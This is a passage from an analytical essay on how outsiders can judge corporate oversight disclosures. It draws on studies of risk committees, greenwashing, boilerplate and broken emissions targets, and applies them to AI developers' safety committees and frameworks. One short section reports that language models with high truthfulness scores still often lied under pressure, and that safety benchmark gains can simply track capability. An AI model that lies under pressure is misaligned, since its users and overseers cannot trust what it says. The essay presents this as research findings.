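| The company considers its "risk culture" | 2% | 4% | 6% | 0.67 |
| The board helps set the appetite for risk | 7% | 9% | 10% | 0.86 |

On average, strong firms disclosed 4.62 of the 11 elements, satisfactory firms 3.54 and fair firms 3.63. Even the best-governed firms left out more than half of the elements on average, and the number disclosed did not distinguish satisfactory firms from fair ones.

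Some elements of a disclosure are much more informative than others. Suppose a reader knows that a company is either strong or satisfactory and thinks the two equally likely. Reading that the board is responsible for risk oversight multiplies the odds that the company is strong by 1.07, raising the probability from 50% to about 52%. Reading that the board receives a report on top risks multiplies the odds by 1.57, raising the probability to about 61%. The second statement is more informative, though neither longer nor more impressive, because it describes an activity that some companies evidently don't have or don't think worth mentioning.

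A missing disclosure can be more informative than one that is present. About 6% of strong firms and 12% of satisfactory ones did not say that the board was responsible. Strong firms were therefore about half as likely to omit this statement, and its absence lowers the probability that a firm is strong from 50% to 33%. But only 15 firms omitted it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Omitting a report on top risks is better evidence because more firms did so, 23 strong and 44 satisfactory. It lowers the probability to about 34%.

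With 81 firms in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.57 runs from about 1.2 to 2.1, so the sentence about top risks might raise the reader's estimate from 50% to anything between 54% and 67%. Multiplying the ratios of all the elements a company mentions can overstate the evidence, because some elements overlap. Firms that reported to the board on top risks very often did so at least annually, so the second element mostly repeats the first. Having a management risk committee was only weakly correlated with reporting on top risks. Multiplying those two ratios gives about 3.3, which would raise 50% to 77%, and that is probably a little too high.

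#### Specificity and length

Companies with better oversight might just write more. The typical strong firm used about 340 words and the typical satisfactory one about 280, so Beasley and colleagues used regressions to separate the effect of length from that of content. The regressions also controlled for firm size, debt, share returns, market risk and earnings volatility.

Among strong and satisfactory firms, each extra element multiplied the odds of being strong by about 1.38. When the researchers looked at length alone, longer statements also went with a strong score, apparently because they tended to contain more elements. When they included both measures, each extra element still multiplied the odds by 1.33, while the effect of length shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

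The researchers also sorted the 11 elements into five groups to see which mattered most. Reports to the board were the only group that predicted the score across all three grades. Acknowledging the board's responsibility did not help predict the score, and neither did discussing risk culture or risk appetite. Such discussion was rare and slightly more common among the fair firms.

#### How far to trust the result

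The result is much weaker across all 243 firms than in the comparison of strong with satisfactory firms. In the full sample, each element multiplied the odds of a higher score by only about 1.14. The researchers called this significant at the 5% level, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the direction they expected. An ordinary two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.08. When they added length to the model, specificity was significant only at the 10% level, again on a one-tailed test. The result for strong versus satisfactory firms is comfortably significant on a two-tailed test.

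Specificity did not distinguish fair firms from either of the other groups. The researchers suspect poor matching, plausibly, since the average strong firm had assets of roughly $31 billion and the average fair firm about $4 billion. That gap in size may have hidden other differences. When they repeated the analysis on 33 firms from three industries where sizes were similar, specificity did separate strong firms from fair ones. But with six explanatory variables, 11 firms in each group are too few to settle much.

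The scores also cover a single year and only companies with rated debt. Only three of S&P's 15 factors deal directly with risk management, so a firm could be rated strong mainly because it had a good strategy and competent managers. S&P's analysts also read proxy statements, so the scores are not entirely independent of them, though an S&P representative told the researchers that the passage on risk oversight was only a minor input.

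For a reader of safety announcements, the study's most important limit is that a strong score doesn't prove that a board constrains the company. S&P's analysts may have seen that a board got good reports without finding out whether it ever stopped anything. The study also included no weak firms, so readers can't learn from it how the worst-run companies, the ones outsiders would most like to identify, describe their oversight.

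### When readers reward detail

If specific statements are a good sign, companies have a reason to make their statements more specific whatever their boards do. Demek tested how investors would respond in an experiment where non-professional investors compared two companies. One company faced higher risks, but both had the same risk-oversight practices. The experiment varied only the amount of detail in the descriptions.

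The investors preferred the safer company, except when the riskier one described its practices in more detail. Then they put more of their money into the riskier company and thought better of its board and managers. Adding detail equally to both descriptions made no such difference. This gives some support to the critics who feared false comfort, although the investors were judging descriptions on paper, not making real investments.

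Demek's result is consistent with the finding about S&P scores because the two studies measured different things. Beasley and colleagues counted the separate practices each company disclosed, while Demek's experiment varied how vividly companies described the same practices. An AI developer could write three paragraphs about how carefully its safety committee deliberates without adding one checkable fact, so a sceptical reader should count the checkable facts and ignore the description around them.

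Counting disclosures works best while companies don't expect it. In 2015, few companies would have written their proxy statements with those 11 elements in mind. If investors began to use the list, satisfactory firms could easily add a sentence about reports on top risks, and the ratio of 1.57 would fall towards 1. A false sentence would carry some legal risk, but firms could truthfully mention even a perfunctory report with almost none.

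### Why standard wording survives

Many companies use standard statements even though specific ones make them look better. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) offers a partial explanation, based on a related kind of disclosure: risk factors, the dangers that a company lists in its annual report. In the United States, adequate warnings can help protect a company's forecasts from shareholder lawsuits, so judges sometimes have to decide whether the warnings were adequate. Congress and the SEC have both made clear that warnings should be specific to the company, not boilerplate.

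In practice, vague warnings protected companies better in court. The study covered 144 lawsuits and measured specificity by how often a company's risk factors named people, places, organisations, dates or amounts. Moving from the first to the third quartile of vagueness lowered the probability that a judge found the warnings inadequate by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%. A broad warning covers more of what might go wrong, and a long one can look diligent. One judge, dismissing a case against Motorola, noted that the company's risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages".

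Across 33,725 annual filings, the SEC's reviewers were less likely to write to a company about its risk factors if the wording resembled that of other firms in its industry. The effect was small. Moving from the first to the third quartile of similarity lowered the probability of a letter by about 0.5%. Wording that was common across the whole economy made no difference. The study suggests that reviewers who specialise in an industry come to treat its usual wording as normal. In a sample of 200 letters, the staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 letters and to remove a risk factor in only seven.

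Companies can easily stay close to the norm by copying wording that has already passed review. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comment letters, which it uses to help clients write their own risk factors.

These are correlations, and companies with vague warnings may have had better warnings in some way the study did not measure. Risk factors also differ from statements about board oversight, because companies use them to warn investors rather than reassure them. But precision is risky in both, because specific statements are easier to prove false.

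A company with excellent oversight also has this reason to be vague. It may even have more to lose from a slip, because it has a better reputation to protect. So boilerplate is weak evidence about whether a company has something to hide. The same is true of boilerplate in an AI developer's announcement that a cautious legal department has reviewed.

The SEC's present leaders share some of the frustration. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that its chairman and a senior colleague complained in February 2026 that risk factors had become too long and defensive. One remedy they suggested was a standard list of baseline risks, which might help readers because anything a company added would stand out. The two officials also objected to "regulation by shaming", meaning disclosure rules that pressure companies to adopt particular governance practices. Item 407(h)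 remains in place so far, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal from November, does not include Item 407 among the rules it would amend.

### Whether having a committee matters

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of the board. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives the deadline as July 1, 2015. Researchers can compare banks that already had such a committee with banks that created one because they had to.

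*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) covers US banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that adopted a risk committee in 2010 or later, when the law requiring one was coming or already in place, did not become less risky afterwards. The researchers looked at share-price swings, losses on the worst days, bad loans and several measures of performance. Another team, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also found no sign that the mandate had reduced risk.

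Banks that had chosen to set up a committee before 2010 lost less on their worst days, but their share prices were more volatile overall and their returns were lower. Stulz and colleagues summarise these mixed results as lower risk. Results were better where committee members had relevant expertise. Going from no expert members to half was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, when the average was about 0.5%. The measure of expertise was generous, since an MBA was enough to qualify.

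Banks that chose to have a committee were already different. They were larger and more complex, for instance, and a bank that takes risk seriously may do many other sensible things besides forming a committee, so its results can't be credited to the committee alone. Compulsory committees may also have had an effect even though risk didn't change, because a good committee might give a board the confidence to take more risk if the bank earns enough in return.

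A risk committee can help an outsider identify careful banks even if it doesn't make them careful, as long as careful banks choose to have one more often than careless banks do. The mandate removed most of this information, so an outsider now learns very little from the fact that a large bank has a committee. Only 20% of banks above the $10 billion threshold had one in 2003, but from 2014 more than 90% did.

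Even a voluntary risk committee does not guarantee that a company will avoid large losses. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, and Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that the bank had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer at the time. This single case cannot show that committees are useless, because nobody counts the losses they prevent.

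#### What committee chairs said

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks, for more than two hours each on average. The chairs said they spoke directly to the chief risk officer instead of relying on the chief executive, and none wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee. The researchers concluded that these committees were not rubber stamps.

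That may well be right, but the evidence is chairs' descriptions of their own committees, and chairs of inactive committees were perhaps less likely to volunteer two hours. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average of 1.7 for how often their committee disagreed with management about risk policy. So little conflict could mean that managers bring only sound proposals or that directors rarely question them, and the same ambiguity applies to Zico Kolter's testimony that nobody at OpenAI pushed back.

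The chairs also reported that their committees spent more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, much of it preparing for inspections and dealing with the results. A legal duty can therefore leave a committee little time to look for new dangers. If a law required every AI developer to have a safety committee, outsiders would learn less from the fact that a developer had one, and they would need to know how the committee spent its time.

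AI developers' oversight bodies are closer to the voluntary kind. No statute required OpenAI to create its Safety and Security Committee, for example, and the committee's members include people who know the subject. However, most banks that set up risk committees before 2010 did so with little public attention, whereas an AI developer can expect headlines. When those headlines bring a company credit for creating a committee, even a company that does not intend to listen to the committee has a reason to create one.

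### No comparable scores for AI developers

Researchers could easily count the facts in AI developers' safety announcements. OpenAI's o1 announcement would get credit for naming the responsible committee and for reporting that the committee had reviewed evaluation results, which is similar to a board receiving a report on top risks. But it would be wrong to apply the ratio of 1.57 to that statement, because the ratio came from comparing public statements with the grades of analysts who could see agendas and minutes. No rater with similar access is known to have graded AI developers on a common scale.

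Another obstacle is that only a handful of developers build the most capable models. Even with 162 firms graded strong or satisfactory, the ratio had a wide margin of error. Grading the same few developers every year would add evidence slowly, because a company's statement tends to repeat what it wrote the year before. In return for access, S&P could also offer companies a credit rating, which they want when they borrow. A safety rater would need similar leverage over developers, perhaps through insurers or large customers who insisted on seeing a grade before signing a contract.

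## Greenwashing by selective disclosure

Without a rater who can see inside AI developers, outsiders have to rely on what the developers choose to publish. A company can mislead them without lying if it reports favourable facts and leaves out unfavourable ones. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) treats this selective disclosure as the defining feature of greenwashing. It gives the example of the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. According to a campaign group's report, the company had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

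### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that leaving out bad news shouldn't fool a reader who thinks about why it is missing. Their argument concerns facts that a company can prove. The company can withhold these facts but, unlike the sender of cheap talk, cannot lie about them.

Suppose three companies have scored 90, 40 and 20 out of 100 on an environmental audit. Investors know the three scores but not which company got which. If nobody publishes their score, investors treat every company as average, at 50, so the company with 90 publishes. The other two now average 30, so the company with 40 publishes too. Investors can then work out that the silent company scored 20. Economists call this process unravelling, and a sceptical reader can start it by assuming the worst about anything missing.

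The process can stop early if silence may have an innocent cause. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of having no audit result to show, and investors can't tell which companies have one. The company with 90 still publishes if it can. If the other two always keep quiet, the average score of a silent company is

(0.5 × 90 + 40 + 20) / 2.5 = 42

The company with 40 does better by hiding its result, because investors rate every silent company at 42, including the worst one. If only 10% of companies lacked a result, the company with 40 would publish, because investors would rate a silent company at 27.5. Silence therefore protects bad companies much better when many companies have no result to publish. Unravelling can also fail when publishing is expensive.

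In *Environmental Penalties and Green Talk*, De Amicis and Falconieri studied the earnings calls of US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. They found that chief executives talked less about the environment in the calls immediately before the announcement of an environmental penalty.

### An audit and a penalty

Lyon and Maxwell added a critic who punishes selective disclosure. In their model, a company has two activities, each of which either succeeds and is worth *u* or fails and is worth *d*. The probability of success, *r*, is public. The manager learns each outcome early with probability *θ*, and investors know *θ* but not what the manager has learned. Everyone will eventually find out both outcomes, but the manager wants a high share price before then.

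The manager can publish proof of any known outcome. If the company reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the manager is hiding a failure, the activist discovers it with probability *α* and imposes a penalty *P*, such as a boycott. The activist does not penalize a company that admits its failure or publishes nothing.

This rule resembles what some activists do. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising. Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change, attracted less of their attention.

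The manager faces a difficult choice only after learning of one success and one failure. The manager can then publish both (full disclosure), only the success (partial disclosure), or nothing. The table gives a worked example with *u* = 100, *d* = 0 and *θ* = 0.5. It shows what the company is worth after each choice, minus the expected penalty *αP*, when investors correctly anticipate how such companies behave.

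| What the manager publishes | 50% chance of success, expected penalty 20 | 80% chance, penalty 20 | 50% chance, penalty 100 | 80% chance, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 |
| The success only | **113** | **147** | 50 | 80 |
| Nothing | 67 | 133 | 67 | **127** |

When investors see a single success from the 80% company at the lower penalty, there is a one-in-six chance that the manager is hiding a failure. Otherwise the manager doesn't know the second outcome, and the company is worth 180 on average. Investors therefore value it at 5/6 × 180 + 1/6 × 100, or about 167, which leaves 147 after the expected penalty. Greenwashing is profitable even though investors know it happens, because they can't tell which companies are doing it.

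At this penalty, companies with a success rate below 20% publish both outcomes, those between 33% and 89% greenwash, and those above 95% publish nothing. In the gaps between these ranges, companies mix two strategies. A company that everyone expects to fail publishes both outcomes because it gains a lot by proving a success and loses little by admitting a failure. When everyone already expects success, publishing another one gains the company too little to be worth attracting the activist's attention.

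If the expected penalty rises to 100, no company greenwashes. Companies below a cutoff of 1/(2 − *θ*), here 67%, publish both outcomes, while those above it publish nothing. The higher penalty makes the 50% company disclose more, but the 80% company withholds even its good news.

Better companies therefore don't always disclose more. At the higher penalty, a company with a 60% success rate publishes 0.72 outcomes on average, one with 70% publishes 0.60 and one with 90% publishes 0.86. Better companies more often have only successes to report, but they are also more likely to disclose nothing when their record is mixed. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that this is why some researchers have found more disclosure among clean companies and others among dirty ones.

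Something like the second result may have happened in Canada after the authorities published guidelines against greenwashing. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, the climate lawyer Lisa DeMarco said some companies' immediate reaction was "we're not going to disclose." She did not think they had abandoned their climate policies, so their silence was poor evidence about their conduct.

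Lyon and Maxwell's remedy is to make it harder for silent companies to claim ignorance. If *θ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoff rises from 67% to 91%, and at the higher penalty the 80% company publishes both outcomes. An environmental management system, which requires a company to measure its impacts, could raise *θ*. In the model, companies have no reason to install one voluntarily, because investors would then hold their silence against them. By the same reasoning, requiring AI developers to run certain safety tests could make their silence more informative even if they didn't have to publish the results.

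### Which companies choose flattering numbers

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, tested how scrutiny affects disclosure among 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the pollutants a company releases, the resources it uses and the damage each does. For each company, they calculated the share of relevant indicators it disclosed and the share of its total damage that the disclosed indicators represented. The difference between these shares is the company's selective disclosure score.

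For example, a railway that discloses 22 of 27 indicators has a first ratio of 0.81. If those 22 account for only 51% of its damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company discloses its less harmful impacts more readily than its worst ones. The average score was −0.10, so companies as a group were slightly more likely to disclose their more harmful impacts.

In the working-paper version, Marquis and Toffel report that more damaging companies disclosed less selectively. A company one standard deviation worse than average on environmental damage scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. They attribute this to heavy polluters expecting critics to check. The number of environmental organisations per head in a company's home country had no effect on the average company, but it widened the gap between clean and dirty ones. Where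 such organisations were one standard deviation more common, the 0.10 difference grew to about 0.12. Civil liberties had a similar but slightly smaller effect.

These are correlations, and the measure itself may produce part of the main one. In some very dirty industries, such as cement, greenhouse gases do most of the damage. A cement company that reports only those gases gets a low score, even if it would have hidden something more embarrassing. The analysis controls for industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

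*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier analysis of 4,484 companies, found that general visibility reduced selective disclosure only where civil society also scrutinised companies. AI developers are highly visible, but few outsiders can check what they report about their committees, so visibility alone may not keep those reports honest.

### Companies that understate what they did

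*Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) compares the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that American electric utilities claimed with what they actually emitted. From 1995 to 2003, utilities could report their cuts to a voluntary government programme, which let them report on individual projects and ignore the company's total. Researchers can't usually check such claims, but utilities also had to give federal regulators certified records of the fuel they burned, from which Kim and Lyon could calculate actual emissions.

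Kim and Lyon measured the gap between reported and actual cuts as (reported cut − actual cut) / reported cut. If a utility reported a cut of 100,000 tons but achieved 80,000, the gap would be 20%. If it had achieved 130,000, the gap would be −30%. Across 54 utilities and 396 annual observations, the median gap was 5.5%. Many utilities reported their cuts roughly accurately, many overstated them, and many understated them, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash".

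Growing utilities were more likely to exaggerate, perhaps because they needed permits and wanted regulators to like them. Utilities in deregulated markets were more likely to understate, especially when profits were low. Kim and Lyon attribute this to shareholders, who had become more important and might suspect managers of wasting money on the environment.

Scrutiny weakened both tendencies. The estimated effect of growth on exaggeration was a little over a third as large in a state with an average number of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as in a state with none. The effect of low profits on understatement fell less, to about 70% of its size in a state with none. The sample included only utilities that had chosen to join the programme, so it may have missed the companies that understated their cuts the most, those that reduced emissions and reported nothing.

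ECGI's *Staying under the radar* describes a recent example of concealment with a political cause, in which some American companies dropped sustainability labels but continued to provide some of the underlying information. By 2025 that information was also becoming less detailed.

AI developers might also have reasons to understate their caution. Investors may dislike delays, and customers may wonder what was wrong with the product. An outsider who assumed the worst from OpenAI's silence would have been wrong about the two formal delays that Zico Kolter later described in court.

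### Evasive language

A company that has to publish unflattering numbers can still be evasive when discussing them. Wu and Yu (2026), in *Strategic Environmental Deception*, studied how American companies discussed the environment on conference calls between 2002 and 2019. They took the ten words on either side of each environmental term, counted those that earlier research had linked to deception, and subtracted the number linked to truthfulness. They then compared the result with the companies' toxic releases relative to sales, across 5,730 annual observations.

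Companies that polluted more used more of the deceptive language. The link was modest: an increase of one standard deviation in pollution went with an increase of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the language score. The score is a crude measure, since a vague manager may just be badly informed. But it was also higher for companies with larger environmental penalties, and the main result held when the researchers used a language model for the scoring.

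The most persuasive test used a change in reporting rules. Between 2011 and 2019, the US Environmental Protection Agency added chemicals to the list of releases that companies had to report. This made some companies look more polluting, even if they polluted no more than before. Their language became more deceptive than that of similar companies that the change did not affect.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Marquis and colleagues, who found that dirtier companies disclosed less selectively, because the two studies measured different things. Critics can notice a missing pollution figure far more easily than they can prove that a manager was evasive, so scrutiny may make a company's figures more complete while its language becomes more evasive.

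Fear of lawsuits may have a similar effect. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) found that after a company was sued over its environmental disclosures, similar companies talked more about the future and less about the past. Readers can't yet check whether a plan will be carried out, so an AI developer's promise to strengthen its reviews deserves much less weight than a report of what a past review changed.

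Wu and Yu found that companies that used more deceptive language had temporarily higher share returns, better environmental ratings and more money from green funds. Some of these advantages faded as better information became available. AI developers might keep such advantages for longer, since better information about their oversight seldom becomes available.

### What AI developers publish and leave out

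The method of Marquis and colleagues can give a rough score for a safety announcement. OpenAI's o1 announcement covered four of the six kinds of claim, so the share disclosed is 4/6, or 0.67. It left out the committee's decision and whether anything changed.

A reader might assign 20 points of importance, with 1 each for existence and meetings, 2 each for authority and what the committee saw, and 7 each for the decision and the change. OpenAI disclosed items worth 6 of the 20 points, or 0.30, so the selective disclosure score is 0.37. These weights are invented, but the score is positive under any weights that give the last two items more than a third of the total. The score favors OpenAI because it gives full credit for vague claims.

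Disclosing an incident is better evidence of openness when the company could have kept it private. OpenAI deserves little credit for disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face could have revealed it. OpenAI's report that it had paused internal work with some Astra models is better evidence, since outsiders would probably never have known about the pause.

Critics can encourage selective disclosure if they attack only the gaps in what developers publish. They can find many more gaps in a 200-page safety document than in a two-page one, so a developer that wants to avoid criticism will publish the two-page one. To avoid rewarding this, critics need to count unpublished documents as gaps too.

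#### Safety scores that rise with ability

Test results can mislead even when a developer publishes all of them. In a study also called *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a general capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests meant to measure safety. The correlation was strong for many benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore make a more capable model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

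The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem it identified did not depend on them. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues published the *MASK Benchmark*, which separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and models with high truthfulness scores still often lied. Readers should therefore ask whether a safety score improved by more than the model's general ability would predict. Some gains in ability make a model safer, for instance when it gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, but they are weak evidence of the developer's effort on safety.

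### Honest reasons for keeping quiet

An important weakness of the comparison with polluters is that an AI developer's disclosures can themselves cause harm. Publishing exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards may help people who want to misuse it, whereas publishing a factory's arsenic releases doesn't help anyone release arsenic. Details of a dangerous capability or an unrepaired security flaw can do similar harm. Careful developers may have more such information than careless ones because they test more, so their silence can be a sign of careful testing.

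These reasons apply much better to methods than to outcomes. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from hearing that a committee reviewed a model, asked for two more weeks of testing and then approved it. However, if a model is already in use, news of a delay to its successor might suggest where to look for a flaw, and a developer in a very small market may not want rivals to know its timetable. The developer could deal with most of these cases by waiting until it had repaired the flaw or released the model, or by publishing annual totals for reviews, delays and refusals.

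How much silence should count against a company depends on how often reasons such as security concerns keep companies with real oversight quiet. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of companies with real oversight would publish the outcome of a review, and so would 10% of companies without it. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, and lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that a company has real oversight from 50% to 40%. If security concerns kept most companies with real oversight quiet, so that only 15% published, the ratio would be 0.85 / 0.90, or 0.94, and the estimate would fall only to 49%.

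Something like the second calculation is reasonable for the technical details of a biological weapons test. The first is closer when the question is whether a committee approved, delayed or refused a release that has since gone ahead, because a developer with a good answer would have little reason to hide it for long.

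## Promises, missed targets and committees without influence

Readers usually can't check a promise when a company makes it, but they can often check a few years later whether the company kept it. Researchers have checked promises about executive pay, share buybacks and emissions targets this way. Many of the companies they studied took credit for a promise and then did little or nothing to keep it.

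### Policies that change nothing

Sociologists call this decoupling, which means formally adopting a policy or body without changing daily practice. Meyer and Rowan developed the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) from research on schools, where official standards satisfied governments and local communities while teachers taught much as before.

Decoupling usually starts when investors, regulators or campaigners press for a reform and the company adopts it on paper. They reward the company straight away, because adoption is the part they can see. Carrying out the reform would cost managers money or limit their freedom, and by then few outsiders are still watching, so practice doesn't change. Nobody has to lie, and some of the people who wrote the policy may have meant it.

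*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) measured how much share prices rose when companies announced long-term incentive plans, which pay top managers only if the company meets goals over three to six years. Shareholders in the 1980s wanted executives' pay to depend more on results, and companies responded with these plans. Among more than 400 corporations, 52% of the plans were empty, meaning the company announced them but did not put them into practice. The table gives the average rise in share price over two days around the announcement, beyond what the market's movement would predict.

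| | Plan carried out | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Company explained that the plan served shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Company did not give that explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Investors evidently couldn't tell the two kinds of plan apart. The explanation roughly doubled the gain from an empty plan, although earlier work by the same researchers had found that plans with an explanation were not really different from those without one. The gains also lasted at least a year, so either investors did not find out that the plans were empty or they did not mind. Worse, companies that had adopted a plan, even an empty one, became less likely to make reforms giving the board more control over the chief executive.

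Some companies are more likely than others to decouple, or adopt a policy without carrying it out. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines buyback plans, in which a company buys its own shares, giving investors cash that managers might have spent on expansion. A plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when. In an average year, companies bought only about 9% of the shares available under their plans. They bought fewer when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because he also chaired it or because most directors had joined after he took over. They also bought fewer when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfinished, so boards may learn from one another that they can leave a plan unfinished without being punished.

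An outsider can look up some of this for an AI developer without seeing meeting minutes. It also helps to know when a company adopted a policy. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that early adopters of these pay plans were more likely to intend to use them, while later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. By that reasoning, the first developer to publish a safety framework gave better evidence of its intentions than the twelfth, which would have stood out for not having one.

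### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Incentive plans are an old example, and investors might have become harder to fool since. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied a newer kind of promise in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. Using company reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, they found 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They included only targets that lasted more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

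| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received press coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before its deadline without having met it. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year, so a disappearance is not always a failure. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

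The researchers could use companies' own figures to check the disappeared targets that called for a cut in total emissions, and found that 63% would have been missed. If the same was true of all 320 disappeared targets, then about 290 companies missed their targets, or 28% instead of the reported 8%. Reported failures can be misleading. Only two energy companies had reported failures, but about 39% let their targets disappear, the highest share of any industry.

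After companies announced these targets, media sentiment about them and their environmental scores from two rating agencies improved, but their share prices did not respond. When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. With only 88 failures, the study may not have detected a small penalty. One agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

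The condition for deterring a lie, *p* × *F* > *B*, also applies to broken promises. If a penalty depends on press coverage, and the chance of coverage is 3 in 88, the penalty would have to be about 29 times the benefit of announcing the target. With the rougher figure of 290 missed targets, it would have to be nearly 100 times the benefit.

The three companies that did get coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted missing their targets in their own sustainability reports. Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose reports the researchers could find, only 26 acknowledged it. FedEx's shares fell by about 4% and Kraft Heinz's by about 6%, relative to expectations, around the time the articles appeared. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares. But if the press only notices failures that companies admit, it punishes only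 the honest companies.

Many current targets also appear off track. Tonello's *Emission Impossible* summarises research published in July 2026 by The Conference Board, a business research group. In 2025, 84% of the companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms disclosed a climate target. Among those with a target for their direct emissions, 58% had reported flat or rising direct emissions since 2021. The figure was 62% for emissions by suppliers and customers, and 40% for purchased electricity. Only 24% of the sustainability executives in a poll were confident about most of their company's targets. Some companies plan to make most of their cuts late and may still meet their targets, but these figures are a bad sign this close to 2030.

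### Environmental committees

A board's environmental committee resembles an AI developer's oversight body more closely than a target does, and the evidence on such committees is mixed. In *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?*, Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho (2013) compared the governance arrangements of companies in environmentally sensitive industries, including board committees, with the companies' environmental performance. They concluded that the arrangements mostly served to manage outsiders' impressions and had little effect on what the companies did. Berrone and Gomez-Mejia (2009) had reached a similar view after studying executive pay in polluting industries. They found that companies with an environmental committee and an explicit policy of paying for environmental results did not reward those results any more than other companies did.

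However, Dixon-Fowler, Ellstrand and Johnson (2017), in *The Role of Board Environmental Committees in Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that companies with such a committee had better environmental performance. The link was stronger in companies that also had a senior environmental manager.

That manager is probably the best clue to why the cases differ. A committee of part-time directors can ask for changes, but somebody inside the company has to turn the request into budgets and deadlines and report back. Where nobody has that job, or where executives earn the same whatever happens, the committee has little influence even if its members are sincere. As with banks' risk committees, the companies that appoint both a committee and a manager may be the ones that already cared, but the combination is a useful sign either way. The lack of public evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security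 Committee has its own staff is therefore more worrying than any vagueness in its announcements.

### When talk changes conduct

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) suggest that a promise can deserve some credit before the company keeps it. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), they argue that a gap between talk and action is a normal part of how organisations change, and that talking about an ideal can help bring it about.

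Their case is strongest for a company that doesn't yet know how to do what it wants to do. If critics treated every unfulfilled promise as hypocrisy, the company would learn to promise only what it already does, and would never commit itself to anything difficult. Once it has announced an ambition, an employee who wants more money for safety can quote the chief executive in a budget meeting, and critics can hold the company to a standard it chose. Managers who began by wanting good publicity may then find it easier to do the work than to keep explaining why they haven't.

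The emissions study offers some support, but only where somebody can hold a company to the standard. Companies whose greenhouse gas emissions got more media coverage achieved their targets more often and let fewer of them disappear, and companies in countries with a freer press also did better. These are correlations, and such companies differ in other ways. Companies that set their targets later tended to have worse environmental records, which may mean that they made their promises after seeing that missing a target had few consequences.

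The best AI example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function", making staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. By its account, this worked for the level called ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters to comply, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

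This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters anyway. But the account is plausible because the ASL-3 promise gave employees a strong argument for building them. Anthropic had defined the level in detail, models were about to reach it, and the cost turned out to be reasonable. Anthropic later gave up on the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined.

### The White House commitments

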